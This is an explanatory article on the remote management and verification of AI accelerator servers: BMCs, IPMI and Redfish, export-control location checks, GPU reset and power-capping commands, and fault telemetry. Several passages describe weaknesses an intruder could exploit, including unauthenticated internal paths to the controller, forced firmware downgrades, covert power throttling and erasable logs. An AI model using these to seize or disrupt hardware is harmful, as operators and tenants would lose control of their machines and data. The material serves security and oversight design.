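# Remote control and verification of AI accelerator hardware over the network

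## How AI chips are reached over a network

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres. Operators usually start and stop the machines, update their software and look for faults over network connections, a practice known as remote management. Chip manufacturers and governments have also taken an interest in these connections, because a chip that engineers can reach remotely can, in principle, also provide remote proof of its identity and approximate location.

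Suppose that a DGX B300 stops responding in a data centre a thousand kilometres from its administrator. The DGX B300 is a server (a computer that does work for other computers over a network) made by NVIDIA, the dominant seller of AI chips. According to NVIDIA, the version with built-in power supplies weighs 168 kilograms, and the machine consumes 14.5 kilowatts. It contains two ordinary processors, which run the operating system, and eight accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. NVIDIA's accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and Google's equivalent is the TPU.

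The administrator first tries to reach the server's operating system the usual way, through an encrypted text connection (SSH), and gets no answer. The operating system may have crashed, for example, a network card may have failed, the power may be out, or last night's update may have left a component with broken firmware. Firmware is the low-level software on a component that starts it up and controls its basic behaviour. Reinstalling the operating system will not fix broken firmware.

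The B300 also contains a small computer called the baseboard management controller (BMC), which has its own network port and keeps running when the rest of the server is off. The server has twelve power supplies and boots only if at least three of them work. With fewer, only the management controller is available, and the administrator logs in to it through a web browser. NVIDIA's *Connecting to DGX B300* describes the virtual screen, keyboard and mouse that then let the administrator work as though standing at the machine.

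A server like this usually belongs to a cluster, a group of servers connected by a fast network so that they can share one job. NVIDIA's reference design for a large cluster has 576 servers, or 4,608 accelerators. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes four networks for the cluster's traffic. One carries the data that accelerators exchange while they compute, one connects the servers to storage, and two are for management. Each B300 server has eight ports of 800 gigabits per second for computing traffic, while its management controller has a single port of 1 gigabit per second, which is enough for commands and temperature readings.

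### In-band and out-of-band access

The administrator's SSH connection was an example of in-band access, which reaches the hardware through software on the server's own operating system. The other attempt used out-of-band access, which goes through the management controller and does not depend on the operating system.

In-band access is cheaper and simpler, and most daily work uses it. In NVIDIA's design, the in-band network connects the services that manage the cluster, and ordinary users submit their jobs over it. Its weakness is that it depends on the same system it is used to manage. An administrator who makes a mistake while changing a distant server's network settings can cut off the connection needed to fix it, and someone then has to go to the data centre in person.

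In-band and out-of-band access differ in the path they take to the hardware, but they can use the same protocol, and even the same cable. The two common protocols for communicating with management controllers are IPMI, whose version 2.0 dates from 2004, and Redfish, a web-based standard first published in 2015. The Redfish specification, *DSP0266 1.19.0*, is maintained by the industry body DMTF and covers both kinds of access.

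Both management networks in NVIDIA's cluster design run over the same physical Ethernet equipment, and the switches separate their traffic by labelling it. For a single server, NVIDIA recommends an isolated, dedicated management network, or a virtual one if a dedicated network is unavailable. Virtual separation depends on the switches being configured correctly, and anyone who can reconfigure them can remove it.

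The out-of-band network connects the management ports of the servers, the storage, the switches and the units that distribute power in each rack. NVIDIA sees no case in which an ordinary user needs direct access to those ports. Remote administrators do need it, so the reference design announces routes for both management networks to the customer's own network.

### Control, diagnosis and verification

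People use these paths for control, diagnosis and verification. Control means changing what the hardware does, for instance by cutting its power or installing new firmware. Diagnosis means checking whether the hardware works. Verification means checking whether claims about the hardware are true, such as that it is the chip the seller shipped, that it runs the firmware its owner says it runs, or that it is in the country listed on its export papers.

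Administrators can often control and diagnose a server through the same interface. NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* describes a single menu in the B300's management controller that offers power commands and firmware updates alongside sensor readings, event logs and a page about the GPUs. That page lists each GPU's identifier, its firmware versions and how many faulty sections of memory it has taken out of use. Having all of this in one place is useful because restarting a frozen server is often the quickest way to test it. But the connection that lets someone read a temperature may also be a control channel, through which they can change what the hardware does.

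Verification resembles diagnosis and can use the same data, but a verifier may not trust the organisation supplying it. An administrator who reads a firmware version from a controller has no reason to suspect that it is false, because the controller belongs to the administrator's own organisation. A foreign regulator who reads the same version has to consider that the organisation might have altered the controller or might be showing a picture of a different server. The B300's controller lets an administrator download certain logs and also erase them. The ability to erase logs is useful for maintenance, but it makes them poor evidence for anyone who distrusts the administrator.

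### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

Verification at a distance therefore leans on cryptography, and four terms cover most of what it needs.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives one that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone checking many megabytes of firmware can therefore compute its hash and compare those 256 bits with the value the manufacturer published.

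A digital signature shows which private key was used to sign a message. Each private key, which stays secret, is a number mathematically linked to a public key that anyone may have. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the message (in practice, usually its hash), and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. If anyone alters the message, the check fails, and without the private key nobody can feasibly compute a signature that passes. However, a valid signature does not show that the message is true. A chip with doctored firmware may be able to sign a false temperature reading, and a thief who copies the private key can sign any message as if it came from the chip.

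The public key alone doesn't show whose it is, so the person checking also needs a certificate, which is a statement signed by an issuer that the key belongs to a given holder. The certificate on the B300's management controller contains a serial number, the public key, the issuer, the holder and the validity dates. The operator can upload a certificate signed by a recognised authority or have the controller generate one and sign it with its own key. A self-signed certificate can still be used to encrypt a connection, but it gives a stranger no independent reason to believe the name on it.

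A valid signature does not show when a statement was signed. A chip's owner could record a true statement signed by the chip on Monday, sell the chip on Tuesday and send the recording to an inspector on Wednesday, and the signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the inspector first sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and accepts only a signed answer that includes it. If the nonce has 256 random bits, the chance that any given earlier recording contains it is about one in 2²⁵⁶, which is negligible. The inspector can therefore conclude that the signer produced the answer after the nonce was sent.

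### Who wants access

Four parties may want to reach the same eight accelerators, and they want different things.

The operator is the organisation that runs the data centre and holds the administrator accounts for its servers. For NVIDIA's large-cluster design, *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes the customer as the owner of the hardware and the party responsible for running the cluster, even when the machines are in someone else's building. The operator needs to control and diagnose the machines every day.

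A tenant is a customer who rents accelerators from an operator. Tenants need to run their own programs, but they should not have access to the management network, where a mistake or a malicious command could affect other customers. A tenant who rents eight B300 accelerators and uploads confidential data may still want proof that the chips are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their firmware.

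The manufacturer designs the chip and usually writes its firmware, so it is best placed to explain an obscure fault. But the manufacturer does not automatically have an account on a machine it has sold, so its support engineers ordinarily need the operator to collect the error logs or give them access.

Governments, by contrast, mostly want to verify that exported chips are still where the exporter said they would be. The United States is close to requiring such checks by law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A treaty inspector would have a similar aim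 but less leverage, with no legal power over the operator or the manufacturer, and the host country would worry about what else the inspector might see.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA would use the software to verify the identity and location of chips during US government inspections. The cloud company under inspection would install the software itself.

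### Two meanings of "remote access"

Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that NVIDIA also announced it would apply new US "remote access" rules to GPU servers worldwide. The term "remote access" can cause confusion here because those rules have little to do with management controllers.

To an engineer, remote access means logging in to a machine from somewhere else. The administrator who revived the B300 had this kind of access, though they may never have run a model on it. In export law, the term generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting it, while the chips stay where they are. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives this as the usual meaning and notes that the new rule does not define the term. A Chinese company that trains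 a model on rented accelerators in Malaysia has remote access in this legal sense, even if it is never given a management password.

The legal sense matters because the law has just changed. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) released a rule to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, and it took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide computing power above a set threshold to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau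 or other countries under a US arms embargo.

The two meanings may overlap. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives in January 2026. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) summarises the bill's definition of remote access as a foreign person using a network connection to access an item under US jurisdiction from a different location. Read literally, that could include a foreign engineer logging in to a management controller from abroad. The Senate's version is narrower. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, it covers only access through cloud infrastructure services, and only by governments, companies and people tied to listed countries. Under that wording, the engineer's login would probably count only if it were part of such a service.

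### Seeing more and exposing more

Remote management works even when everything else has failed, which makes it both useful and dangerous. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains that the ability to reconfigure servers and install firmware while the machines are off also enlarges the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can try to enter. An intruder who takes over management controllers can gain lasting, hard-to-detect access to a whole fleet. An outside overseer adds to this problem, because someone has to create an account, open a connection or install a program before the overseer can see anything. A connection that only sends reports outward is less dangerous than one that accepts commands, but the software that writes the reports still runs on the operator's machines, and somebody has to be able to update it.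 If the operator closes every such path, the overseer must take the operator's word or send people to inspect the hardware. How much an overseer can learn without giving attackers a way to seize the hardware depends on what the overseer needs to know and how little access that requires.

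## Remote control through the server's management controller

The management controller that the B300's administrator logged in to has its own processor, memory and flash storage, and runs its own operating system, usually a version of Linux. Many server makers use controller chips from the Taiwanese company ASPEED. These chips also contain a simple graphics circuit, which produces the picture that a remote administrator sees.

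The controller runs on standby power, a small supply that stays on whenever the server has mains electricity, so only cutting the mains stops it. According to Moore's *Lights Out*, a 2026 talk on the security of these controllers, the controller starts first when someone plugs a server in, and it accepts network connections before the server's own processors have run any firmware.

The controller has its own storage and its own list of accounts, so replacing the server's disks and reinstalling the operating system does not remove changes made to the controller, such as an added account. An operator can try to remove them by upgrading the controller's firmware, but the controller itself reports the version number that confirms the upgrade, so a compromised controller could report a false one.

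### OpenBMC

For many years server makers wrote the controller's software themselves or bought it from specialist companies such as AMI, and outsiders could not inspect it. OpenBMC is an open-source alternative that any manufacturer can use and adapt. Facebook and IBM began separate projects under that name in 2014 and 2015. In March 2018 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, took on a combined project built around IBM's version. IBM used OpenBMC in the servers of Summit and Sierra, two US Department of Energy supercomputers.

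NVIDIA's own machines use both approaches. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* gives commands for the B300 that contain the name AMI. Its *Redfish Commands for Compute Tray*, which covers the servers in the rack-sized GB200 systems, has a sample login that contains the name OpenBMC.

Open code lets outsiders look for flaws, and manufacturers can share the repairs. But a single flaw in shared code can affect servers from several manufacturers. A foreign inspector could read OpenBMC's source code, but manufacturers modify it, and reading it does not show which version a particular server runs.

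### What one login gives

With a single login, an administrator can use the virtual screen and keyboard, send power commands, update firmware, control the server's boot media and open its serial console. The serial console is a plain-text connection that shows the server's startup messages and accepts typed commands, even when the server's own network connection has failed.

These powers are enough to set up a new machine from another building. In Cisco's guide to one of its GPU servers, the administrator signs in to the management controller and checks that the machine is the right one. The administrator then upgrades the firmware and installs the Ubuntu operating system from a file on another computer. The GPU software is installed after the operating system is working.

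Control over boot media is probably the most far-reaching of these powers, because it determines what software the server runs. The administrator gives the controller the location of a disk image, and the controller presents that image to the server as though someone had inserted a disc. On the B300, the administrator can also change the order in which the server tries its disks and network cards at startup, and the new order stays in place until someone changes it again. An intruder with this control could start their own operating system and read any unencrypted disk.

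The B300's controller normally installs firmware only if it is newer than the installed version. An administrator can override this with the `ForceUpdate` setting. This is useful when a new release causes problems, but it could also let someone reinstall an old release with a known flaw. Signature checks would not necessarily prevent this, because NVIDIA signed the old release too.

On GB200 servers, the administrator can remotely cut the power at once, imitate pulling out the power cord, or ask the operating system to shut down cleanly. Another setting determines whether the server starts again after a power cut. If an intruder sets the server to stay off, a brief power cut becomes a longer outage.

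NVIDIA's GB200 controller has three account roles: Administrator, Operator and ReadOnly. An outside overseer who only wanted to check readings could use a ReadOnly account, but the server operator's administrator would create that account and could later remove it.

### IPMI and Redfish

IPMI and Redfish can carry many of the same instructions, but an IPMI command is a short string of numbers and a Redfish command uses readable names. NVIDIA's *Managing Power Capping* gives examples of both. To read a server's total power limit through IPMI, the administrator sends the codes `0x3c 0x80 0x05`. The reply is `c8 32`, two bytes in hexadecimal (base 16). The administrator has to know to read the second byte first, which gives 32c8, or 13,000 watts.

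The byte order in this format is easy to get wrong. NVIDIA's template for setting a limit puts the most significant byte first, but its worked example puts the least significant byte first. The example sends `0x70 0x17` to set a limit of 6,000 watts. A controller that read those bytes in the template's order would interpret them as 28,695 watts.

Redfish works more like a website. Each part of the server has an address, and the controller returns named values over an encrypted web connection. A GET request reads data, a PATCH request changes a setting, and a POST request usually starts an action. In the reply to a power query, for example, `Reading` is the power a GPU is using and `SetPoint` is its limit. Someone new to the server can usually work out what such a reply means.

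Redfish commands still vary between manufacturers. NVIDIA places a GPU's power limit among the measurements for that GPU, while Lenovo's *PATCH* page places it in a list of controls for the whole chassis. NVIDIA's B300 follows version 1.7.0 of the Redfish specification, well behind DMTF's 1.19.0. Some servers still need the old numeric IPMI codes. In Lenovo's *GPU OAM power capping settings (trained technician only)*, a technician who replaces a system board uses these codes to read the old power limit and set it again.

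Large buyers want to reduce these differences because they run equipment from several suppliers. A working group of AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA has drawn up a list of Redfish resources that every GPU baseboard should provide. *GPU Profiles for Hyperscale Use Cases* (Sathappan, Ramachandran and Wu) describes the list and a tool that checks whether a product meets it. A common list would also help an outside overseer, because one program could then read the same information from different manufacturers' machines.

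IPMI, the older protocol, often remains enabled alongside Redfish, the newer one. On the B300, one user account can work with both, so a password stolen through IPMI may also give access to Redfish. IPMI has known weaknesses in how it handles passwords, and NVIDIA recommends disabling it on GB200 servers whose operators do not need it.

### From the management controller to the accelerators

The server's management controller usually controls the accelerators through a second management controller. In a typical eight-GPU server, this second controller is on a separate baseboard that holds the accelerators and the chips that connect them. Sathappan and colleagues call it the accelerator management controller, or AMC, and NVIDIA calls its version the HMC. The server's controller sends Redfish commands to the baseboard's controller over an internal connection.

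The GB200 guide shows the two controllers as separate devices, `BMC_0` and `HGX_BMC_0`. Each has its own firmware and event log, and an administrator can restart either one. NVIDIA warns that forcing `HGX_BMC_0` to restart may also restart the server. On the B300, NVIDIA has disabled several ways of restarting the second controller, citing security.

The connections from the AMC to the chips are slower and simpler than an office network. They include I²C, a two-wire link common in electronics, and its successor I3C. Devices on these links can communicate through MCTP, a protocol that carries messages between parts of a computer. Each device gets a numeric address called an endpoint ID. Blocker, Bodner and colleagues explain in *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces* how a plug-in accelerator card joins this network. After the power comes on, the server's management controller finds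 the card and assigns it an ID. If the card has more devices behind it, the controller gives it a block of IDs to distribute among them. The card must be ready within 60 seconds.

MCTP carries messages between devices, and a second protocol, PLDM, defines what the management messages mean. PLDM has several numbered types. Type 0 lets the controller find out which commands a device supports, type 2 covers monitoring and control, and type 5 covers firmware updates.

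Under type 2, anything the controller can read is a sensor and anything it can change is an "effecter". A temperature sensor, for example, has an ID, a unit of measurement and a record of which chip it belongs to. Blocker and colleagues' specification requires sensors for temperature, power and health where the hardware has them. Its effecters include a power limit and a reset. The controller must be able to collect temperature and power readings once a second, which is frequent enough for adjusting the fans.

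The specification also covers how the controller identifies the server's devices. Each plug-in card has a small memory chip listing its manufacturer, model, part number and serial number. This list is useful for an inventory, but someone with suitable equipment could rewrite it, so the controller also uses SPDM, a protocol for cryptographically checking a device's identity and firmware.

Some commands exist only for testing. Blocker and colleagues define Redfish commands that cause an error at a chosen memory address so that engineers can check how the system responds. An attacker could use the same commands to make healthy hardware look faulty.

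AMI's *NVIDIA® GPGPU Accelerator Pack* (2024), an add-on for its controller software, supports NVIDIA boards with or without the second controller. It can manage up to 255 accelerators in one system and enable or disable them individually. Single plug-in cards may have a small controller of their own. AMD's *Alveo Card Out-of-Band Management Specification for Server BMC* describes one that communicates with the server's controller through PLDM and MCTP.

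Even with standby power, a management controller may not list the server's accelerators. According to Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail*, the company's controller deliberately leaves the GPU baseboard out of its inventory while the server is off. An overseer who counted accelerators through such controllers would miss every one in a server that was off at the time.

AMD's large accelerators use a similar design. ServeTheHome's *This is the AMD SMC for its Instinct UBB* shows the second controller, which sits on the eight-GPU baseboard for AMD's MI300X and MI325X and manages that baseboard rather than the whole server. It is a small card, apparently with an ASPEED AST2600 chip, that a technician can slide out after removing a few screws. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) indicates that the MI300X controller runs OpenBMC and accepts Redfish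 commands. The baseboard therefore contains a second small computer whose firmware someone has to update and check.

### Resetting one GPU

Suppose the third of a server's eight GPUs has stopped responding while the other seven are still working. Restarting the whole server would interrupt those seven, so the administrator wants to reset only the faulty one.

Redfish treats a GPU as a type of processor, and the current standard includes a reset action for processors. Manufacturers do not have to offer it. On a server that does, and that names its GPUs as the B300 does, the administrator would send a POST request to this address:

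`/redfish/v1/Systems/HGX_Baseboard_0/Processors/GPU_SXM_3/Actions/Processor.Reset`

The address runs from the general to the particular. It names the GPU baseboard, then its processors, then the third GPU and finally the action. The body of the request gives the type of reset, such as `ForceRestart`. The command then passes through several stages:

1. The server's management controller checks the administrator's user name, password and role. It would refuse a read-only account.
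2. The controller forwards the request to the accelerator management controller on the baseboard.
3. The accelerator management controller turns the request into an instruction for the chip. With PLDM, this means changing the reset effecter, and MCTP delivers the message to the right endpoint ID. Some manufacturers use their own commands or a dedicated reset wire instead.
4. The GPU restarts, and a success or error code travels back to the administrator.

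Any program using that GPU loses the data it had in the GPU's memory. If the GPU was part of a large training job, the job may have to stop and resume from its last saved copy. The operating system's GPU driver also has to set up the chip again. An out-of-band command can reach the GPU without warning any of this software, so manufacturers may restrict when a reset is allowed. NVIDIA's *Reset Control* describes such a restriction on its BlueField network cards, which permit a hard reset only when every connected server is sending a particular reset signal.

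### Lowering a power limit

A power limit is a gentler form of control. When a GPU reaches its limit, it slows down to stay within it. The administrator can start by sending a GET request to the resource that holds one GPU's power and temperature data:

`/redfish/v1/Systems/HGX_Baseboard_0/Processors/GPU_SXM_3/EnvironmentMetrics`

In NVIDIA's sample reply, the GPU is using about 64 watts and has a limit of 700 watts. The administrator may choose any limit from 200 to 1,000 watts. To lower the limit to 500 watts, the administrator sends a PATCH request to the same address with a `SetPoint` of 500. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* shows this kind of request for B200 and GB200 systems. On older H100 servers, NVIDIA's power-management software instead sends a policy that divides a total power budget among the server's components.

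The request follows the same route as a reset until it reaches the baseboard. NVIDIA's own protocol, SMBPBI, then carries the management controller's out-of-band limit to the GPU. The GPU's built-in firmware also sets a maximum, and a user of the server's operating system can set another limit with a tool called nvidia-smi. A unit inside the GPU applies the lowest of these limits.

This rule favors the operator over a tenant. If the operator sets a 500-watt limit out-of-band, a tenant with full control of the operating system can use nvidia-smi to lower the limit to 400 watts but not to raise it to 700. The operator cannot use the limit to turn the chip off, though, because the lowest permitted value in NVIDIA's example is 200 watts.

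Operators routinely use power limits because a data centre's electricity supply restricts how many accelerators it can run. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta manages about 83,000 GB200 accelerators. They projected that lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would cut each chip's performance by only 5 per cent and its power use by almost 17 per cent, so Meta could run more chips on the same supply. Meta planned for 960 watts per chip, then raised the limit to 1,020 after measuring how much power the racks used.

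Meta also changes the limits while jobs are running. Its software, Dimmer, starts lowering them when a piece of power equipment approaches 97 per cent of its capacity. Servers receive and apply the new limits in less than a second. If a server stops receiving regular signals from Dimmer, it returns to a safe limit by itself, so a software failure should not overload the power equipment.

How quickly a power limit takes effect may depend on whether the operator sets it in-band or out-of-band. POLCA, an earlier system for reducing power in an emergency, allowed 40 seconds for out-of-band commands to take effect. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that in-band limits on NVIDIA's B200 take effect much faster than that. An operator may therefore prefer in-band control for quick adjustments and keep the out-of-band limit as a ceiling that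 tenants cannot raise.

Ardestani and colleagues explain that accelerators training a model together must wait for the slowest one, so limiting a single GPU can slow the whole job. An intruder who controlled one management controller might therefore delay work on thousands of chips without switching anything off. To detect this, the operator would have to notice that one power limit had changed.

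### Dedicated and shared network ports

Because the B300's management controller has its own network port, the operator can give it different access rules from those for ordinary traffic.

Other servers let the controller share a port with the operating system. The controller sends its data through the server's network card over a connection called NC-SI. The card separates the two kinds of traffic by their network addresses and labels. Both use the same cable and the same port on the network switch.

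Sharing a network port between the server and its management controller saves a cable and a switch port for every server, which adds up in a large data centre. It also makes mistakes more likely, because the person who wrote the network's access rules may not have realised that a management controller was behind the server's port. Sharing can also make recovery harder, because if the server's network card fails, the administrator may lose both the normal connection and the one meant for emergencies.

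An operator cannot always tell from a network diagram which arrangement is in use. Many boards support both, and Moore found that an IPMI command can switch between them. The command requires administrator rights on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco servers, but only the lower Operator role on Huawei servers. To confirm that management traffic is separate, an overseer would have to check the controller's settings as well as the cables.

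### Paths between the server and its controller

A controller with its own network port still has direct connections to the server inside the machine, and some of these accept commands without a password.

One of the oldest links between a server and its management controller is the keyboard controller style (KCS) interface, which lets software on the server send IPMI commands to the controller. An administrator can use it to configure a new controller that has no network address yet, or to replace a forgotten password. But according to Moore, OpenBMC gives commands that arrive this way full administrator rights. Someone with full control of the server's operating system could therefore create an account on the controller, choose its password and log in over the network. OpenBMC includes a filter that can restrict these commands, but operators have to turn it on.

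Some other manufacturers have built similar shortcuts. On HPE's older iLO 4 controllers, software with full rights on the server could log in automatically through an internal connection. Certain ASPEED chips also shipped with hardware links that let the server read and change the controller's memory.

A manufacturer can require a login even on an internal connection between a server and its management controller. The B300 has an internal network link that lets software on the server send Redfish commands to the controller without using the external network, and NVIDIA's example for this link includes a user name and password. Requiring a login on this link does not protect any older interface beside it.

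Access in the other direction, from controller to server, is partly intentional. The server is designed to accept input from the controller's virtual keyboard and to start from its virtual boot disk. Dell's controllers also supply small disk volumes containing programs that the server runs before its operating system starts. On HPE's iLO 4, researchers found that the controller could read and write a 16-megabyte section of the server's memory. This required no program on the server, and the operating system could not detect it.

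Attackers might also reach the management controller through the server's components. Moore notes that a device on the internal MCTP network may need no credential beyond its connection to that network. A counterfeit network card, for example, could send the controller false information about itself, or a malformed reply designed to exploit a software flaw.

The danger depends partly on what a tenant rents. Tenants who rent virtual machines normally have no access to the server's physical interfaces, because they reach the hardware only through the operator's software. Tenants who rent whole servers may control the operating system completely. If such a tenant can take over the management controller from inside the server, they may be able to attack other servers through the management network. An intruder on the management network could also reach the tenant's data through the controller.

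Internal paths also limit what an overseer can learn by watching the management network, because commands sent from the server to its own controller never cross that network. For instance, the tenant who could not raise the 500-watt limit with nvidia-smi might use an unprotected internal path to create an administrator account on the management controller and change the out-of-band limit there.

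## Remote monitoring and fault diagnosis

Before an administrator can reset a faulty GPU, they have to find out which one it is. This can be difficult in a large training job, because when one accelerator stops, the thousands waiting for it stop too. *Minder* (Deng, Shi et al., 2025) reports that a training job at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, can have two faults a day on average, and that a fault may halt the job for hours.

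Operators look for faulty machines using telemetry, the measurements that hardware reports about itself. A monitoring program on each server collects the telemetry and sends it to a central database. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a South Korean cluster of 63 servers with 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Its monitoring software collected 751 kinds of measurement every 30 seconds, totaling about 126 gigabytes in 55 days.

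### What the hardware reports

The basic signals are power, temperature, clock speed and utilisation, and they are most useful in combination. An overheating GPU lowers its clock speed to prevent damage, so a high temperature with a low clock speed suggests a cooling fault. Utilisation can mislead because NVIDIA's standard figure is the share of time the GPU was running any program at all. A GPU waiting for data from a faulty neighbouring GPU may show 100 per cent utilisation, but its power use will usually be well below normal.

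Operators also compare each server with others doing the same work. When a GPU in Lablup's cluster lost its connection, the number of interrupts (requests from devices for the processor's attention) that its server handled every 30 seconds fell from about 300,000 to between 70,000 and 100,000, while the other servers' figures stayed steady. But across the ten failures that Lablup analysed in detail, no single measurement stood out every time, even when the same server failed twice in a similar way.

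Accelerators have separate counters for memory errors. An accelerator's memory holds hundreds of billions of bits, and occasionally one flips. Memory with an error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data, commonly 8 for every 64 data bits. Each check bit covers a different selection of data bits, so the pattern of failed checks identifies a single flipped bit, and the hardware flips it back. If two bits in the same group have flipped, the checks reveal an error but not which bits to fix. A few corrected errors are normal, but an uncorrectable one usually ends the program using that memory.

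The links between chips also count errors. GPUs in a server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, and reach the CPUs over PCIe, the standard connection for plug-in cards. Both links detect damaged data and resend it, so a failing link may slow down long before it breaks.

NVIDIA's driver, the software through which the operating system controls a GPU, reports faults as numbered Xid errors. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, tracked these errors on Delta, a system at the University of Illinois with 1,056 GPUs. Some of the codes seen on Delta and in Lablup's cluster are:

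| Xid | Meaning | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Invalid memory access, often a program's own mistake | Restart the program |
| 48 | Two flipped bits that ECC could not correct | Reset the GPU |
| 79 | GPU no longer reachable over PCIe | Restart the server |
| 94 | Uncorrectable memory error confined to the affected program | Restart the program |
| 119 | GPU's internal control processor not answering | Reset the GPU |
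| 145, 149 | NVLink error | Reset the GPU |

These codes are better for explaining a failure than for predicting one, because an Xid error for a hardware fault usually appears only after the GPU has halted. Some faults never produce one. Over about 55 days, one of Lablup's GPUs replaced 254 rows of its memory with spare rows, at an accelerating rate, and then disappeared from its server without any Xid error.

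### Which path the signals take

Most detailed signals arrive in-band. The driver writes Xid errors to the operating system's log, and NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) uses the driver to read utilisation, clock speeds, memory errors and NVLink errors. GPUd, an open-source monitoring program, checks each server for similar faults. The agent for NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, uses both DCGM and GPUd.

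Temperature, power and general health readings also arrive out-of-band, through the management controllers. The list of standard Redfish resources from Sathappan and colleagues also includes memory and port metrics, so a controller that follows it can report some memory and link errors without the operating system's help. The controller generally cannot show which program was running when an error occurred.

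Having both paths helps an operator narrow down a fault. If the in-band reports stop but the management controller still shows normal power and temperature, the operating system or its network connection has probably failed. If the controller also stops responding, the server may have lost its mains supply.

### From alert to repair

One memory fault on Delta made a server unavailable for 19 hours, according to Cui and colleagues. Two bits flipped in the memory of an H100 GPU, the driver logged Xid 48, and the user's job failed. An H100 can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one, but only when it resets, so the administrators drained the server (stopped it from receiving new jobs) and then reset the GPU. If the GPU had run out of spare rows, a reset would not have repaired it.

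ByteDance has automated most of this work. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes software that checks each server's GPUs, network and system log every few seconds. If a GPU becomes unavailable, the software immediately stops the job and removes the server. Network faults often clear up by themselves, so for those it acts only after a few alerts.

Other failures do not point to a particular server. After a communication error, for example, the software runs NVIDIA's diagnostic programs on the GPUs, then tests the connections inside each server, and finally has neighbouring servers exchange data. It replaces any server that fails with a spare that has already passed its own checks. If every server passes, the software treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job. If the job fails again, the software undoes recent changes to the training code.

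Simple measures resolve many failures. In 19 jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs, removing a server based on live checks resolved 33 per cent of failures, restarting 23 per cent, and undoing code changes 9 per cent.

When a job freezes without an error message, ByteDance's software compares what the programs on each server were doing and removes the group of servers that differs from the rest, even if some of them are healthy. In one case it removed six servers, and several days of testing later showed that two of them had defective GPUs. Leaving the four good servers idle for those days wasted much less computing time than making the whole job wait for an exact diagnosis.

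A server removed from the pool may need a reset, new firmware or a replacement part. It may still not be ready for work after a technician has fitted the part. Lablup's operators once replaced hardware without renewing the associated GPU licences, so the repaired servers could not rejoin the pool, and automatic attempts to restart the job failed for hours.

### Health checks and deliberate errors

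A passive health check reads signals the hardware already produces, so it can run during a job. An active check gives the GPU a known task and examines its answer or speed, which usually means taking the GPU off production work. NVIDIA's monitoring agent runs passive checks continuously and other checks periodically. Meta runs active tests on servers already out of service for repairs or a firmware update, and covers its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days (Meta, 2025).

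An unhealthy server can pass such a test. *Guard*, which presents a system for finding slow servers, points out that common communication and stress tests check whether a server works but often miss one that works too slowly. Its system therefore monitors performance during training and also tests servers systematically offline.

Operators also need to test the reporting path, since a machine with a broken alarm looks the same as a healthy one. They can do this by causing an error on purpose, for instance with the Redfish commands that Blocker and colleagues define for injecting memory errors. The same specification covers PCIe errors, from a damaged packet to a failed connection. An engineer could inject one correctable memory error into a GPU and check that the counter rises, the monitoring agent reports the error and the alert reaches the right person.

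Injecting faults can also test an automatic repair system. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) covers how to choose which faults to inject so operators can see how such a system responds. An outside overseer might also request a harmless error on a chosen GPU to check whether a telemetry feed is live, but an operator who controlled the feed could add a false entry.

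### Silent data corruption

A faulty GPU can also compute a wrong answer without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. ECC mainly protects stored data, and a GPU also contains a lot of arithmetic and control logic that lacks this protection. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in a data-centre GPU, notes that faults in this logic can corrupt results despite the chip's other safeguards.

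Telemetry records the chip's physical condition and the errors the chip has detected, so it cannot catch silent data corruptions (SDCs), which are wrong results that the chip does not detect. A multiplication that gives the wrong product can take the same time and power as a correct one. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Clock speeds, temperatures and status registers looked normal, and ECC counts had no relation to the wrong results.

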